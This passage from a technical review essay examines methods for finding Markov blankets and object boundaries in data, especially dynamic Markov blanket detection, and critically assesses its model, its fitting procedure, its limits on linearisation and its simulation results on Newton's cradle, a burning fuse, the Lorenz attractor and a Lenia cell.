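Some of these results follow from the procedure itself. Each round keeps only the slow mixtures, so later rounds have to be slower, as Friston and colleagues point out. The limit on distance favours compact particles, and folding the hemispheres together favours left-right symmetrical ones. Because the pruning kept only two-way couplings, the brain also has thick blankets like those in the line of seven. The first of the 57 particles has one internal state, 29 active states and 44 sensory states, an arrangement Friston and colleagues compare to a fried egg. At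 the coarser scales, some of the estimated activity patterns would grow exponentially forever, which is impossible in a real brain. They attribute this to the linear approximation.

The bigger problem is that the partition is not unique. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that a different seed, number of internal states or threshold would give a different result, and call their choice of seed "sensible but somewhat arbitrary". They also leave open whether a best partition exists. They originally wanted a practical tool for dividing up brain scans, but found the theory, including the question of uniqueness, too involved for a simple procedure.

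One of their suggestions is to generate many partitions and look for properties that all of them share. This seems a sensible test for objects as well, since a real object should be found from many different seeds. The line of seven would rightly fail, because no part of it stands out from the rest.

### Unsupervised Agent Discovery

Unsupervised Agent Discovery, which Gunnar Zarncke posted on LessWrong on 22 December 2025, is meant for recorded data with no equations of motion. It therefore begins with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The code has five steps:

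1. Filter out variables that show too little activity.
2. Group the rest into N clusters, putting variables with high mutual information together.
3. Test whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing up to a small amount ε of leftover mutual information between inside and outside.
4. If the tests fail, reduce N, so that some clusters merge, and try again.
5. Label the variables in each cluster as sensory, active or internal, and treat everything else as external to it.

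Zarncke's blanket condition requires the next internal state and the next external state to be independent, given the present internal, sensory and active states. Testing this can reveal an external variable that acts directly on the inside, provided the variable changes slowly enough for the next external state to reflect its present value. The condition misses an internal variable that acts directly on the outside, because the present internal state is already held fixed. It would also accept {3, 5} as the blanket of element 4 in the line of seven, because it does not check whether a blanket variable responds to both sides.

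Zarncke tried the code on simulated agents, each a simple state machine, in a shared environment. When agents interacted or shared resources, the code quickly merged them into one, because step 4 merges agents whenever a leak exceeds ε. Zarncke thinks the boundary of a working agent lies wherever the agent can best turn inputs into useful outputs, but the code does not search for that boundary.

Agents that do exactly the same thing merge too. Zarncke's example is solar panels in different places that all respond to sunlight in the same way. The code puts them in one cluster, and they then pass the blanket test as a single agent. Zarncke eventually decided that this made sense, but it would be a problem for anyone trying to count identical copies of an AI system.

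The code also mislabels variables that rarely change, unless the recording is very long. Zarncke avoided this by modifying the simulated agents to eliminate rare changes, which isn't possible with real data.

The test needs a lot of data even when every variable changes often. Suppose one binary variable is inside the blanket, one is outside and ten make up the blanket itself, and that all 1,024 combinations of blanket values are equally common. With 10,000 samples, the simplest estimate of the conditional mutual information averages roughly 0.08 bits even if the true value is zero. If ε were below that average, the code would usually merge clusters that are separate.

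The post also proposes ways to infer an agent's memory and goals once its boundary is known, but Zarncke had not yet added these to the code. According to the post, the method cannot yet discover agents in real-world data. A 2026 Foresight Institute project page, *Gunnar Zarncke*, still describes the method as something to be developed.

### Blankets built from histories

*Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) defines a boundary by the information each side's past contains about the other side's future. It avoids state blankets partly because they rule out private memories. With a state blanket, any information the inside shares with the outside must be present in the blanket's current state, so a squirrel can remember where it buried a nut only if the memory shows in what it is currently sensing or doing.

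The causal blanket method starts with a system already split into two parts, X and Y. Two histories of X are equivalent if they lead to the same prediction of Y's next step, whatever Y has done so far. For example, suppose X displays a digit at each step and Y is a door that opens after two even digits in a row. The door's next step depends only on whether the last two digits were both even, so X's histories fall into two classes. The class that X's history currently belongs to is the active variable. Grouping Y's histories in the same way, by what they predict about X, gives the sensory variable, and the two variables together are the causal blanket.

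Rosas and colleagues prove that every split has exactly one causal blanket, apart from relabelling. The system does not have to be in a steady state, and its next step can depend on the distant past. In the line of seven, splitting {3, 4, 5} from the rest makes 3 and 5 active and 2 and 6 sensory, as long as the time steps are short. This is the same blanket, {2, 3, 5, 6}, that the parents-children-coparents rule gave for element 4. But the split between {4} and the rest also has a causal blanket, {3, 4, 5}, and so does the split between {1, 4, 7} and the rest. The method can therefore describe an object's boundary only after someone has found the object.

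Rosas and colleagues suggest comparing splits by measuring how much the next states of X and Y still depend on each other once both histories are known. If this dependence is zero, the causal blanket makes the two trajectories independent, so it is also a path blanket. If it is positive, the recording could be too slow, or the two parts could behave as an integrated whole that should not be divided. However, in a simulation with independent noise and short time steps, the dependence is zero for every split, so it cannot single out an object.

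The measure might be more useful on real recordings, but estimating it would take a lot of data. Even if X and Y are each a single binary variable, ten steps of history from both give about a million combinations. The paper does not test the method on data.

The working draft *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026) proposes first choosing the scale by grouping states to maximise effective information, which is how much the present state reveals about the next when all present states are equally likely. The method would then learn a graph of information flow at that scale and treat the boundaries of tightly connected clusters as blankets. The draft reports no experiment.

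### Things that exchange their parts

The coupling method and Unsupervised Agent Discovery give each variable a single role for the whole period they analyse. This works for a cell whose membrane stays in place, but not for something that keeps exchanging its material. Friston wrote in 2013 that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because gas molecules stream through its surface and destroy any pattern of interactions almost at once. By 2019 he was treating the flame as a challenge for future work, and assumed that blankets keep the same members over a suitable period. Finding a flame, or a wave moving through water, requires a method that lets roles change over time, as DMBD does.

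## How does dynamic Markov blanket detection work?

Beck and Ramstead designed DMBD for objects that exchange their parts, such as a flame moving along a fuse. They argue that requiring a blanket to keep the same members excludes these objects but includes too many others, because any connected stretch of the fuse would count as an object whether or not it was burning.

Allowing blankets to move greatly increases the number of possible blankets. If each of five elements can be external, blanket or internal at each of 100 time steps, they can be labelled in more than 10²³⁸ ways. About 10¹⁹² remain even if no element can switch directly between internal and external. Most of these labellings pick out nothing of interest. As Beck points out in a comment on LessWrong, every node has a Markov blanket, so having one can't be what makes something an object.

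Beck and Ramstead therefore add Occam's razor, choosing the labels that give the simplest description of how the whole system moves. DMBD fits a model with a few variables that have a blanket structure built in, and infers which of those variables best accounts for each element at each moment. This avoids listing candidate blankets and scoring them one by one.

### The model

The data are measurements of many small elements over time, where yᵢ(t) is the measurements of element i at time t. An element might be a particle, described by its position and velocity, or a fixed location on the fuse, described by its temperature, fuel and oxygen supply.

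Behind these measurements, DMBD assumes three short lists of hidden numbers, the macroscopic variables. The list s(t) summarises what the external elements are doing, b(t) the blanket elements and z(t) the internal ones. Joined end to end they form x(t), which follows a linear rule:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B + noise

Here B is a constant offset and A is a matrix that determines how strongly each macroscopic variable affects the next value of each other one. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, writes A out in blocks:

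| | Effect of s | Effect of b | Effect of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Next s** | A_ss | A_sb | 0 |
| **Next b** | A_bs | A_bb | A_bz |
| **Next z** | 0 | A_zb | A_zz |

The two zero blocks prevent s and z from affecting each other directly.

Each element also has a label ωᵢ(t), which is S, B or Z. Labels change at random at each step, with probabilities given by a matrix T. This matrix also has zeros, so an element can't move between S and Z without spending at least one step as B. The documentation for *pyDMBD*, the software for the method, mentions objects that exchange matter with their surroundings "or put on pants", in which case the pants change from external to blanket.

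The label determines which macroscopic variable an element's measurements depend on:

yᵢ(t) = C_ω x(t) + D_ω + noise

C_ω is the emission matrix and D_ω is another offset, with one pair for each label. C_S has zeros in every column that would multiply b or z, so an external element depends only on s. Similarly, C_B uses only b and C_Z uses only z. These restrictions tie the blanket structure to the elements. Without them, the zeros in A would mean little, because a change of variables can put zeros in the corners of almost any matrix.

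Unlike Friston's coupling method, this model doesn't represent which elements affect which. It includes no special relationship between neighbouring particles, and the blanket elements don't have to surround the internal ones. Leaving out the interactions between elements makes the model much smaller. In the fuse experiment, Beck and Ramstead recorded three quantities at 200 locations. A linear model of how those 600 numbers affect one another would have 360,000 coefficients. Since s, b and z have four numbers each, A has only 144 coefficients, and 32 of those are fixed at zero.

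With several objects, each has its own blanket variable and internal variable, and all share a single environment variable, s. Three objects therefore need seven labels. Each object's blanket interacts only with that object's internal variable and with s, so objects can affect one another only through the environment.

### How much of a blanket the zeros provide

The zeros in A ensure that the next value of z doesn't depend on the present s once the present b and z are known, and the same holds with s and z exchanged. By default, the software also makes the noise in each macroscopic variable independent of the noise in the others. Its documentation advises against allowing shared noise because the code can't stop s and z from sharing it.

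This does not guarantee a path blanket. A single component of b can still respond to both s and z, which is why the symmetric chain had no path blanket. A stricter version could divide b into a sensory part that does not respond to z and an active part that does not respond to s, which would require only a few more zeros in A.

The blanket structure holds between the macroscopic variables, but it may not hold exactly between the elements. Each blanket element gives only a noisy reading of b, so knowing the measurements of every blanket element would still leave slight uncertainty about b, and internal and external elements could remain correlated through that uncertainty. The model also has a value for b when no element carries the blanket label.

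### Roles

In the model described so far, all elements with the same label have the same predicted measurements because they share one emission matrix. This would poorly describe a ring-shaped membrane, whose particles are all in different places. It would also fail for the surroundings of a flame, because the fuse is full of fuel ahead of the flame and has none behind it, yet both stretches are external.

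DMBD solves this by giving each label several roles, each with its own emission matrix and offset. One external role could predict plenty of fuel and another none, with both predictions depending on s. An element switches between roles by the same kind of random process as before, but it cannot switch directly from an internal role to an external one. The probability that an element is external is the sum of the probabilities of its external roles.

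Several linear maps can together approximate a curved relation between the macroscopic variables and the measurements. The *pyDMBD* documentation reports more sensible results with a few roles per label than with one, especially for travelling waves.

### Fitting the model

Only the measurements are known at the start. The labels, the macroscopic variables and all the matrices have to be estimated together, although each would be fairly easy to estimate if the others were known. DMBD therefore starts from a rough guess and improves them in turn:

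1. Update the labels. For each element, compare its measurements with what each role predicts, then combine the evidence from the whole recording.
2. Infer s, b and z over the whole recording from the elements that currently seem to depend on them.
3. Update the matrices, offsets and noise levels to fit these estimates.
4. Repeat until the estimates settle.

The code differs slightly from this order, in that it updates the emission matrices before it infers s, b and z.

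As an example of the first step, suppose an element has a measurement of 3. The current estimates predict 0 if it is external, 2 if it is blanket and 5 if it is internal, each with a noise variance of 1. If the three labels were equally likely initially, the measurement alone makes them about 1%, 81% and 18% likely. Now suppose the element was certainly external one step earlier, and that staying external and joining the blanket are equally likely. It can't be internal yet, so the probability of blanket rises to about 98%.

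The algorithm passes forwards through the recording to collect evidence from earlier measurements, then backwards to collect evidence from later ones. The second step estimates s, b and z with the same kind of forward-backward pass, weighting the elements by their label probabilities. An element that is 81% likely to be blanket has 81% of its full weight in the estimate of b.

Each of these passes is exact, given the current estimates of everything else, and doesn't treat separate moments as independent. DMBD is approximate because it treats the uncertainties about the labels, the macroscopic variables and the matrices as independent, when in fact they depend on one another. For example, a recording may have two good explanations, one in which z follows the elements on the left and another in which it follows those on the right. The correct answer would allow for both, but DMBD tends to settle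 on one.

These steps are meant to raise the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a score that measures how well the model fits the data, minus a penalty for how far the fitted matrices, labels and variables depart from what was assumed beforehand. If an extra number in b improved the fit by 30 units but added 50 to the penalty, the ELBO would be higher without it. The penalty therefore favors simpler models, a form of Occam's razor. In the fuse experiment, the model could use twelve macroscopic dimensions and twelve roles, but used only about six dimensions and seven roles.

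The procedure can stop at a solution that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists. Beck and Ramstead therefore fit each model at least ten times, with 50 passes through the data each time, and keep the result with the highest ELBO. For the same reason, Possati recommends repeated runs for C-DMBD, a variant with added design requirements. The solution with the highest ELBO is not necessarily the most probable, because the ELBO is only a lower bound on the probability of the data, and the gap between the bound and that probability can differ from one solution to another.

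With one object, the ELBO also doesn't distinguish the inside from the outside. If s and z have the same size, the same number of roles and the same prior assumptions, swapping them throughout the model gives the same ELBO, so which one to call the object is a matter of interpretation. With several objects this symmetry disappears, because only the environment borders every blanket.

### What the user has to supply

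DMBD is unsupervised in the sense that nobody tells it which elements belong to an object. The user still makes several choices that affect the answer:

| Input | What the user decides |
|---|---|
| Observed elements | What counts as one element, and which measurements describe it |
| Number of objects | One by default, or several that share an environment |
| Macroscopic dimensions | How many numbers s, b and z each contain |
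| Roles | How many emission matrices each label has |
| Control signal (optional) | Recorded outside influences on the macroscopic variables |
| Regressors (optional) | Known quantities that help to predict the measurements directly |

The user chooses the elements before any inference. In the fuse example, the elements are locations, so the flame can pass through them. If the user grouped all the measurements into one element, the whole system would get a single label at each moment, and the method could not separate inside from outside.

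The number of objects and the dimensions act like upper limits, because the model can leave some of its capacity unused. In an artificial-life experiment, Beck and Ramstead allowed eleven objects, and the model used five.

The offsets can cause a less obvious problem. With a suitable offset for each role, the model may be able to describe the data fairly well as a set of clusters, without any dynamics. The labels would then show which measurements look alike but give little information about what interacts with what. The *pyDMBD* documentation suggests removing the offsets from the emission equation to discourage this.

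Running time limits how large the macroscopic variables can be. According to the documentation, the main bottleneck is the forward-backward pass for s, b and z, which inverts many matrices whose size equals the total number of macroscopic dimensions. The computation needed for a standard matrix inversion grows with the cube of the matrix's size, so going from 12 dimensions to 120 multiplies it by about a thousand. At 12 dimensions the algorithm is still fast. Possati ran 40 iterations of C-DMBD on 30 elements and 50 time steps in under five seconds on an ordinary processor.

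### When two objects are of the same type

Beck and Ramstead define an object's type by the statistics of its blanket, meaning the probabilities of the trajectories the blanket can follow. Finding the blanket therefore doesn't establish the object's type. Beck explains in the LessWrong comment that a blanket only specifies the domain of the distribution that defines an object.

The idea comes from system identification, a branch of engineering that characterises a device by how its outputs relate to its inputs. An object's blanket contains all its inputs and outputs. A mechanical and a digital thermostat are therefore the same type of object if they exchange the same signals with the room, with the same probabilities, even if they work differently inside. For a flame, the defining fact could be that the temperature at its front equals the ignition temperature, wherever the front is. Beck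 and Ramstead turn such facts into equations of motion using the principle of maximum caliber, which selects the distribution over trajectories that stays closest to the known physics while satisfying the stated conditions.

They apply the same definition to agents. Two agents with the same blanket statistics have the same policy, the rule that relates what an agent senses to what it does. This condition is stronger than earning the same reward, since agents can earn the same reward by different methods.

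Under this definition, an object's type depends on its environment, an awkward consequence that Beck and Ramstead accept. The same thermostat switches on more often in a draughty house than in a well-insulated one, so its blanket statistics differ between the two. One could instead compare only how outputs respond to inputs, but even this would cover only the situations that occur. Two agents could match throughout a recording and still behave differently in a situation that neither has encountered.

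The software returns label probabilities, estimates of the macroscopic variables and the fitted matrices. It doesn't return an object's type, so users have to compare the fitted blankets separately to tell whether two objects are of the same type.

### Why the fitted model can't forecast

The general form of DMBD allows nonlinear dynamics and lets the blanket variables influence how labels change. Beck and Ramstead dropped both features from the version they tested to keep inference manageable. They say this version partitions systems sensibly but is unreliable for prediction.

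One reason is that a linear model treats any nonlinear motion as noise. For example, a number x between −1 and 1 might follow the deterministic rule x(t+1) = 2x(t)² − 1. Over a typical long run, any value of x and its negative are equally likely, and both lead to the same next value. The best straight-line prediction is therefore always zero, so a linear model of x alone would attribute all of its movement to chance.

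The other problem is that the labels drift during a forecast, because there are no measurements to keep them in place. Suppose external and internal elements each have a 10% chance per step of joining the blanket, and a blanket element has a 10% chance of becoming external and a 10% chance of becoming internal. An element known to be external at the start has a 51% chance of being external after ten steps and a 35% chance after thirty, barely more than the one in three expected from guessing. Each element's label drifts separately, so the predicted object dissolves even if the real one would stay together.

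Letting b influence the labels would help hold objects together, and Beck and Ramstead include this influence when they simulate test data from the model. But it makes inference harder because the elements' labels can no longer be updated separately. For future work, they propose switching linear dynamics, in which a system follows one linear rule for a while and then changes to another.

### Can any dynamics be made linear?

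Beck and Ramstead justify the linear rule by appealing to the mathematician Bernard Koopman's work. The *pyDMBD* documentation makes the argument more strongly. It states that some nonlinear transformation of the measurements always gives linear dynamics, and that the roles provide a nonlinear transformation, so the method is still quite general.

A nonlinear system can be made linear by tracking more quantities. For the rule x(t+1) = 2x(t)² − 1, we can track a list containing x, its next value, the value after that, and so on. At each step every entry takes the value of the entry after it, which is a linear rule. But the list must be infinite. Written in terms of the present x, each entry is a polynomial of twice the degree of the one before, so no finite set of entries determines the rest by a linear rule. Schlosser and Korda (2021), in *Sparsity structures for Koopman operators*, describe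 an infinite-dimensional state as the drawback of making a nonlinear system linear. DMBD has only a dozen or so dimensions, so it cannot hold the whole list.

Some systems have an exact finite linear version. Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, give the example of a point in the plane that spirals towards a circle. Three variables are enough to make its motion linear. Two describe its direction from the centre, and the third is a function of its distance from the centre that decays at a constant rate. This works everywhere except at the centre, where the point would stay still.

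Liu and colleagues also prove that this exception is part of a general rule. A limit set is what a trajectory approaches in the long run, such as a resting point or a repeating cycle. If a system's trajectories stay bounded and it has more than one limit set but no more than countably many, then any continuous map into a finite-dimensional linear system sends all the limit sets to the same place. A ball that can settle in either of two hollows would have the same macroscopic values in both. Adding data doesn't help, because with enough samples at short enough intervals, no continuous map that keeps the two resting places apart can fit the data exactly.

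Liu and colleagues list the Lorenz system, one of DMBD's test cases, among the systems that have no continuous, one-to-one linear version. Chaos also explains why, because nearby trajectories of a chaotic system separate exponentially, which cannot happen in a finite-dimensional linear system whose motion stays bounded.

These results rule out exact linear versions, but DMBD needs only an approximate one. Its roles also let it switch between maps, which matters because Liu and colleagues show that a discontinuous map can sometimes succeed where every continuous one fails. But in a nonlinear transformation the macroscopic variables would determine which map applies, whereas DMBD's roles change at random, with probabilities that don't depend on s, b or z. The model can be used to infer from the measurements that a ball has moved to the other hollow, but its dynamics can't explain why the ball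 moved or predict when it will move.

Linearity is even harder to achieve when the model includes recorded outside influences, such as an agent's actions. According to *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (Shang, Haseli and colleagues, 2026), systems with control inputs generally have no exact linear version, even in infinitely many dimensions. An exact linear version exists only if all the nonlinearity can be confined to a part of the system that the inputs don't affect.

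For a method that looks for blankets, there is a further difficulty: making a system linear can destroy the separation between inside and outside. Take a system in which s stays constant, b increases by s at each step, and z is multiplied by b:

- s(t+1) = s(t)
- b(t+1) = b(t) + s(t)
- z(t+1) = b(t) z(t)

Here s affects z only through b. Making the third equation linear requires a new variable, bz. Its next value is (b + s)bz = b²z + sbz, which requires two more variables, b²z and sbz. Because sbz combines all three original variables, it doesn't belong inside, outside or in the blanket. A better choice of variables sometimes avoids this, and here logarithms would turn the product bz into a sum. But the existence of a linear version doesn't guarantee one with zeros in the right places. Schlosser and Korda show that some structure survives for any part of a system whose motion depends only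 on itself. If s and b influence each other, and b and z do too, the only such part is the whole system.

The labels can be wrong as well as the forecasts, because DMBD assigns the labels that make linear motion fit best. If a single nonlinear object behaves in two distinct ways, the best fit may give each behaviour its own label. DMBD's boundary will then separate two phases of one object instead of an object from its surroundings.

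## What has dynamic Markov blanket detection found in simulations?

Beck and Ramstead tested DMBD on four simulated systems: Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, the Lorenz attractor and a cell-like cluster of particles. They wanted it to find objects that have a compact description and largely agree with human intuition. For each system, they trained the model on all the data and showed the run with the highest ELBO. The fuse result is the most convincing. In the other three, at least some of the labels mark phases of a system's behaviour instead of separating an object from its surroundings.

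### Newton's cradle

The simulated Newton's cradle has five balls hanging in a row, just touching. Beck and Ramstead pulled as many as three balls aside by the same random angle, then nudged every ball slightly so that no two runs were identical. When a released ball hits the row, it stops, and the ball at the far end swings out.

For comparison, they tried a static method, based on Friston's 2019 monograph, that uses the forces between the balls. It always found a single object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging. This is to be expected, because a ball can push only its neighbours. The couplings therefore form a short line in which the middle ball is the best connected, as the middle element was in the line of seven.

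DMBD usually found one of two partitions. With a single ball swinging, they look like this:

| | Ball 1 swinging on the left | Ball 5 swinging on the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Most common partition** | 1 internal, 2–5 external | 5 internal, 1–4 external |
| **Second most common** | 1 external, 2–5 blanket | 5 internal, 1–4 blanket |

In the most common partition of Newton's cradle, the object is whichever ball is moving. The blanket label appears only on the end balls during a collision, and most of the time no ball has it. In the second partition, the blanket is the set of balls at rest. Balls that swing together always share a label. Beck and Ramstead point out that people also tend to see the cradle in one of these two ways, as a single pendulum or as two interacting groups of balls.

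They explain the brief blanket labels in the first partition by saying that the force has to pass through the boundary. But the model would assign those labels anyway, because it doesn't let an element switch directly between internal and external. The force also passes through the middle balls, which this partition treats as external. The second partition is closer to the physics, since the resting balls carry momentum from one end to the other.

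Neither partition ever has internal, blanket and external elements at the same time. While ball 1 swings, the first has no blanket elements and the second has no internal ones. Beck and Ramstead found that the macroscopic variables were highly correlated, even when no ball had the matching label. They take this as a sign that the internal and blanket variables represent the environment, as the free energy principle would suggest. However, the whole cradle repeats a single cycle, so almost any variables that describe its parts would be correlated.

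### A burning fuse

The fuse is a row of fuel particles spaced at slightly irregular intervals. A particle ignites when it reaches a critical temperature and then heats its neighbours, so a flame travels along the row. Oxygen diffuses in from the side as the flame travels. Flames in this model can move smoothly, periodically or chaotically. Beck and Ramstead varied the fuel along the fuse, the oxygen supply over time and the ignition temperature to produce a range of behaviour, and some flames went out partway along the fuse.

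The data came from 200 flames, with fuel, oxygen and temperature recorded at 200 locations and 800 time points, so DMBD had to infer 32 million labels. In the solution with the highest ELBO, the flame is internal, the edges of the reaction zone are the blanket and the rest of the fuse is external. The blanket used two roles, one for the front of the zone and one for the back, and the flame used one, which leaves about four for the rest of the fuse. When a flame went out, its labels disappeared.

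In the fuse simulation, all three groups exist at once and in a sensible order along the fuse. The order is partly built in, because the switching rule makes each location pass through the blanket group as the flame arrives and leaves. Even so, DMBD tracked an object that no fixed set of locations could describe, and did so without a definition of a flame.

The macroscopic variables were less intuitive. The internal variable had little correlation with the flame's position and seemed to represent only the heat released. The external variable tracked the position best. Beck and Ramstead hadn't expected this, and they connect it to research on how organisms and their environments shape each other. A simpler explanation may be that the labels already show where the flame is, so the internal variable doesn't have to encode it. The surroundings also change steadily as the fuse burns, and anything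 that changes steadily will correlate with the position of a moving flame.

Some runs instead labeled the burned stretch behind the flame as the object, or the region releasing heat as the blanket. Beck and Ramstead call these solutions less sensible and report that they had lower ELBOs, but don't say how much lower. The solutions aren't obviously wrong, though. In a worked example earlier in the same paper, Beck and Ramstead place a flame's boundary at the point separating burned from unburned fuse, which is close to making the heat-releasing region the blanket.

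### The Lorenz attractor

The Lorenz attractor simulation has only one element, a point moving through three-dimensional space. The point circles one of two roughly flat lobes, then crosses to the other at times that are hard to predict. DMBD labelled the point internal near the left lobe, external near the right lobe and blanket while it was crossing between them.

Beck and Ramstead suggest that this could represent one object changing its identity as it goes through a phase transition. That fairly describes a change in behaviour, but with a single element there is never both an inside and an outside at the same time. Under the switching rule, any labelling that uses both of those labels must also put the blanket label between them.

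The Lorenz equations don't contain a blanket either. Each pair of the three variables is directly coupled in at least one direction, so none of them separates the other two. Calling one lobe the object and the other the environment is also arbitrary, since reversing the signs of two of the variables swaps the lobes.

The labels therefore identify two regimes of behaviour. This can be useful, but existing statistical models, such as switching linear dynamics and hidden Markov models, already do it by assigning each moment to one of several hidden states. The experiment doesn't show that a blanket structure adds anything to these models.

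### A simulated cell

Particle Lenia is an artificial-life simulation in which particles attract or repel one another depending on the distance between them. In Beck and Ramstead's example, a random soup of particles gathers into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. The membrane then develops rotating arms that resemble flagella, and the nucleus tightens. Eight other particles move between the nucleus and the membrane.

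Each of the eleven objects allowed had two macroscopic dimensions for its blanket and two for its inside, with a single role for each to encourage compact objects. The five that the model used were:

- the initial disordered soup
- the simple membrane
- the membrane with flagella
- the loose nucleus
- the tight nucleus

DMBD counts the membrane and the nucleus twice each, because each changes its behaviour partway through. Most people would probably count two parts here, or three with the particles in between. The model treats each part's two stages as separate objects with separate variables, and nothing in it links the earlier membrane to the later one. That would be a problem for anyone who wanted to count objects or follow one through time. One could defend the double count by saying that the membrane becomes a different type of object when it grows flagella, since Beck and Ramstead define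 types by how a blanket behaves, but the model still doesn't represent it as one object that changed type.

The eight particles in between regularly disturb the nucleus as they move around it, and their labels keep switching back and forth between objects. It is hard to say whether this is a mistake, since nobody has defined which object they belong to.

### How good is the evidence?

Beck and Ramstead write that DMBD "correctly labels" the components of all four systems, but they judged this by eye and report no accuracy scores. None of the systems has an agreed set of correct labels. One could measure accuracy by generating data from the DMBD model itself, so that the true labels are known, and counting how many the algorithm recovers. The paper mentions simulating such data for testing but reports no results.

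The experiments also don't test whether the labels meet the paper's own standard. According to its discussion, good labels are useful for prediction, generalisation and compression, and a label that doesn't reduce uncertainty about the observations is meaningless. Testing for generalisation requires data that the model hasn't seen, but Beck and Ramstead trained every model on the complete data set. Since DMBD's forecasts are unreliable, a fairer test than predicting the future would be to hide some of the measurements in a new run, such as the temperature at every tenth location on the fuse, and see how well the model fills them in.

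The fuse model needed only about six macroscopic dimensions to describe 600 measurements at each moment, which is some evidence of compression. But it also assigned a label to every location at every time step, and a proper measure of compression would have to count the large amount of information in those labels.

The static method is the only baseline in any of the experiments, and by design it ignores how the balls move. Ordinary clustering would have been a stronger baseline. The fuel, oxygen and temperature at a location are probably enough to tell whether it is unburned, burning or burned, so an algorithm that groups similar measurements might find the flame without modelling any dynamics. DMBD itself can work in much the same way if the user leaves its offsets in.

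Another useful comparison would be to fit DMBD again without the zeros in A, so that the internal and external variables can affect each other directly. If a system has a blanket, the version with the zeros should have a higher ELBO, because it fits about equally well with fewer coefficients. If removing the zeros raises the ELBO, the labels may still pick out something interesting, but there would be little reason to call it a blanket.

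### Later results

Few results have followed the 2025 paper. The *pyDMBD* software includes example scripts for two more systems, a flock of birds that splits up and Friston's primordial soup, but its documentation doesn't describe their results. The soup would be a good test case because Friston's coupling method has already divided it into particles.

Possati applied C-DMBD, the variant with design requirements, to simulated cups. Each cup has seven measurements, including temperature, heat flow and wall thickness, at each of 30 points along its height. The requirements specify, for example, how hot the outer surface should be, and the algorithm penalises labellings that don't meet them.

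The requirements had a large effect on the blanket. One experiment used data from a double-walled cup with an outer surface at about 31 °C. The requirements for an espresso cup gave a blanket of 3 points, and those for a travel mug gave a blanket of 21 points from the same data. In another experiment, Possati raised the target temperature for the outer surface from 25 to 80 °C in small steps. The blanket stayed at 2 points until the last step, when it jumped to 11.

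In the third experiment, all 30 points had nearly the same signal, so almost nothing distinguished an inside from an outside. The algorithm still returned a blanket of 6 points for the espresso cup and 3 for the travel mug, and all five runs agreed in each case. Agreement between runs is therefore not enough to show that the data contain a boundary. This matters for DMBD because its procedure also includes repeated runs.

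These experiments provide little evidence of DMBD's accuracy. The simulation has a known blanket structure, but Possati reports the blankets' sizes and not how many points the algorithm labelled correctly. The implementation is also much simpler than the original. It averages each point's measurements over time and compares the result with the average for each label, so shuffling the time steps would leave the labels unchanged. Possati presents the results as an illustration of the theory's internal consistency, not as empirical validation.

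*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) reports a more rigorous test, though it didn't use DMBD. Pearson simulated two chemicals that react and diffuse across a surface, forming spots that grow, divide, compete for one of the chemicals and die. He outlined each spot from its chemical concentrations and chose the net flow of the two chemicals across the outline as the candidate blanket. Pearson then tested whether the concentration in a spot's core was independent of the concentration just outside, once the flow was known.

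The concentrations inside and outside the supposed blanket were not independent given the flow, which was meant to separate them. Accounting for the flow weakened their correlation from −0.24 to −0.19, removing nearly 40% of the variance they shared. But their mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relations, rose by 73%, from 0.075 to 0.130 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

Pearson's explanation is that the flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides, so someone who knows the flow and the inside concentration can partly work out the outside one. Conditioning on the concentrations at the boundary worked better but reduced the dependence by only 19%. A band of the surroundings about as thick as a spot's radius did screen off everything beyond it. Pearson notes that the same would be true in any field with short-range interactions.

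The main test covered only single moments, so it concerns state blankets and does not show whether the spots have path blankets. It also covered only a few candidate boundaries. Still, the spots look at least as much like living cells as the Lenia cluster does, and an algorithm that outlined them neatly would seem successful if judged by eye.

A similar test could be run on DMBD's labels. For the fuse, it would check whether the state of the unburned fuel ahead still helps predict what the flame does next, given the flame's present state and the history of the blanket locations. Beck and Ramstead don't report such a test for any of their four systems.

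## Are the blankets found in the system or made by the model?

Even if DMBD's labels passed a test like Pearson's, the boundary might still depend partly on the person who set up the analysis. Any test of conditional independence uses variables that somebody chose to measure, and other variables might have put the boundary elsewhere. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) raised this concern in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets* and argued that a blanket in a model doesn't by itself establish a boundary in the world. They were writing about the free energy principle, but every search algorithm involves the same kind of choices.

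### From a graph to a physical boundary

Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. The conditional independences in a probabilistic model, which a graph usually represents, determine where its Markov blankets lie.
2. The modeller decides which variables the graph contains, and chooses its arrows by weighing fit to the available data against complexity.
3. The location of a blanket therefore depends partly on the modeller's data, purposes and level of detail.
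4. A physical boundary, such as the edge of an organism, exists whatever model anyone uses.
5. So finding a blanket in a model doesn't establish a physical boundary, unless some further premise explains why this model's blankets match divisions in the world.

Bruineberg and colleagues call a blanket in a model a "Pearl blanket" and a real boundary between a system and its surroundings a "Friston blanket", a name they credit to Martin Biehl. They compare Pearl blankets to the contour lines on a map, which are only a device of the mapmaker, and Friston blankets to rivers, which also exist in the landscape. In their view, the literature on the free energy principle began to treat Pearl blankets as real boundaries. Some papers describe a blanket as "inducing" independence between inside and outside. This gets the definition backwards, since the independence is what makes a set of variables a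 blanket.

"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" also distinguishes two research programmes. In "inference with a model", a scientist or an organism uses a model, which may contain Pearl blankets, to infer something hidden. In "inference within a model", the blanket marks the boundary of the system doing the inferring. Only the second programme could settle where a mind or an organism ends, and it needs a further premise to do so.

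Friston's primordial soup did much to blur this distinction, because its blanket looked so much like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find the resemblance unsurprising, given short-range forces and closely packed molecules. They also ask why Friston built the adjacency matrix from electrochemical influences alone, when the molecules also push each other. The choice probably matters, because molecules with no electrochemical influence on others could still push their neighbours, and some of them might qualify as internal if the matrix included those pushes.

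### A hammer in the blanket

Their most detailed example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer can make neurons in the patient's spinal cord fire, and so can a motor command from the patient's brain. When the neurons fire, the leg kicks.

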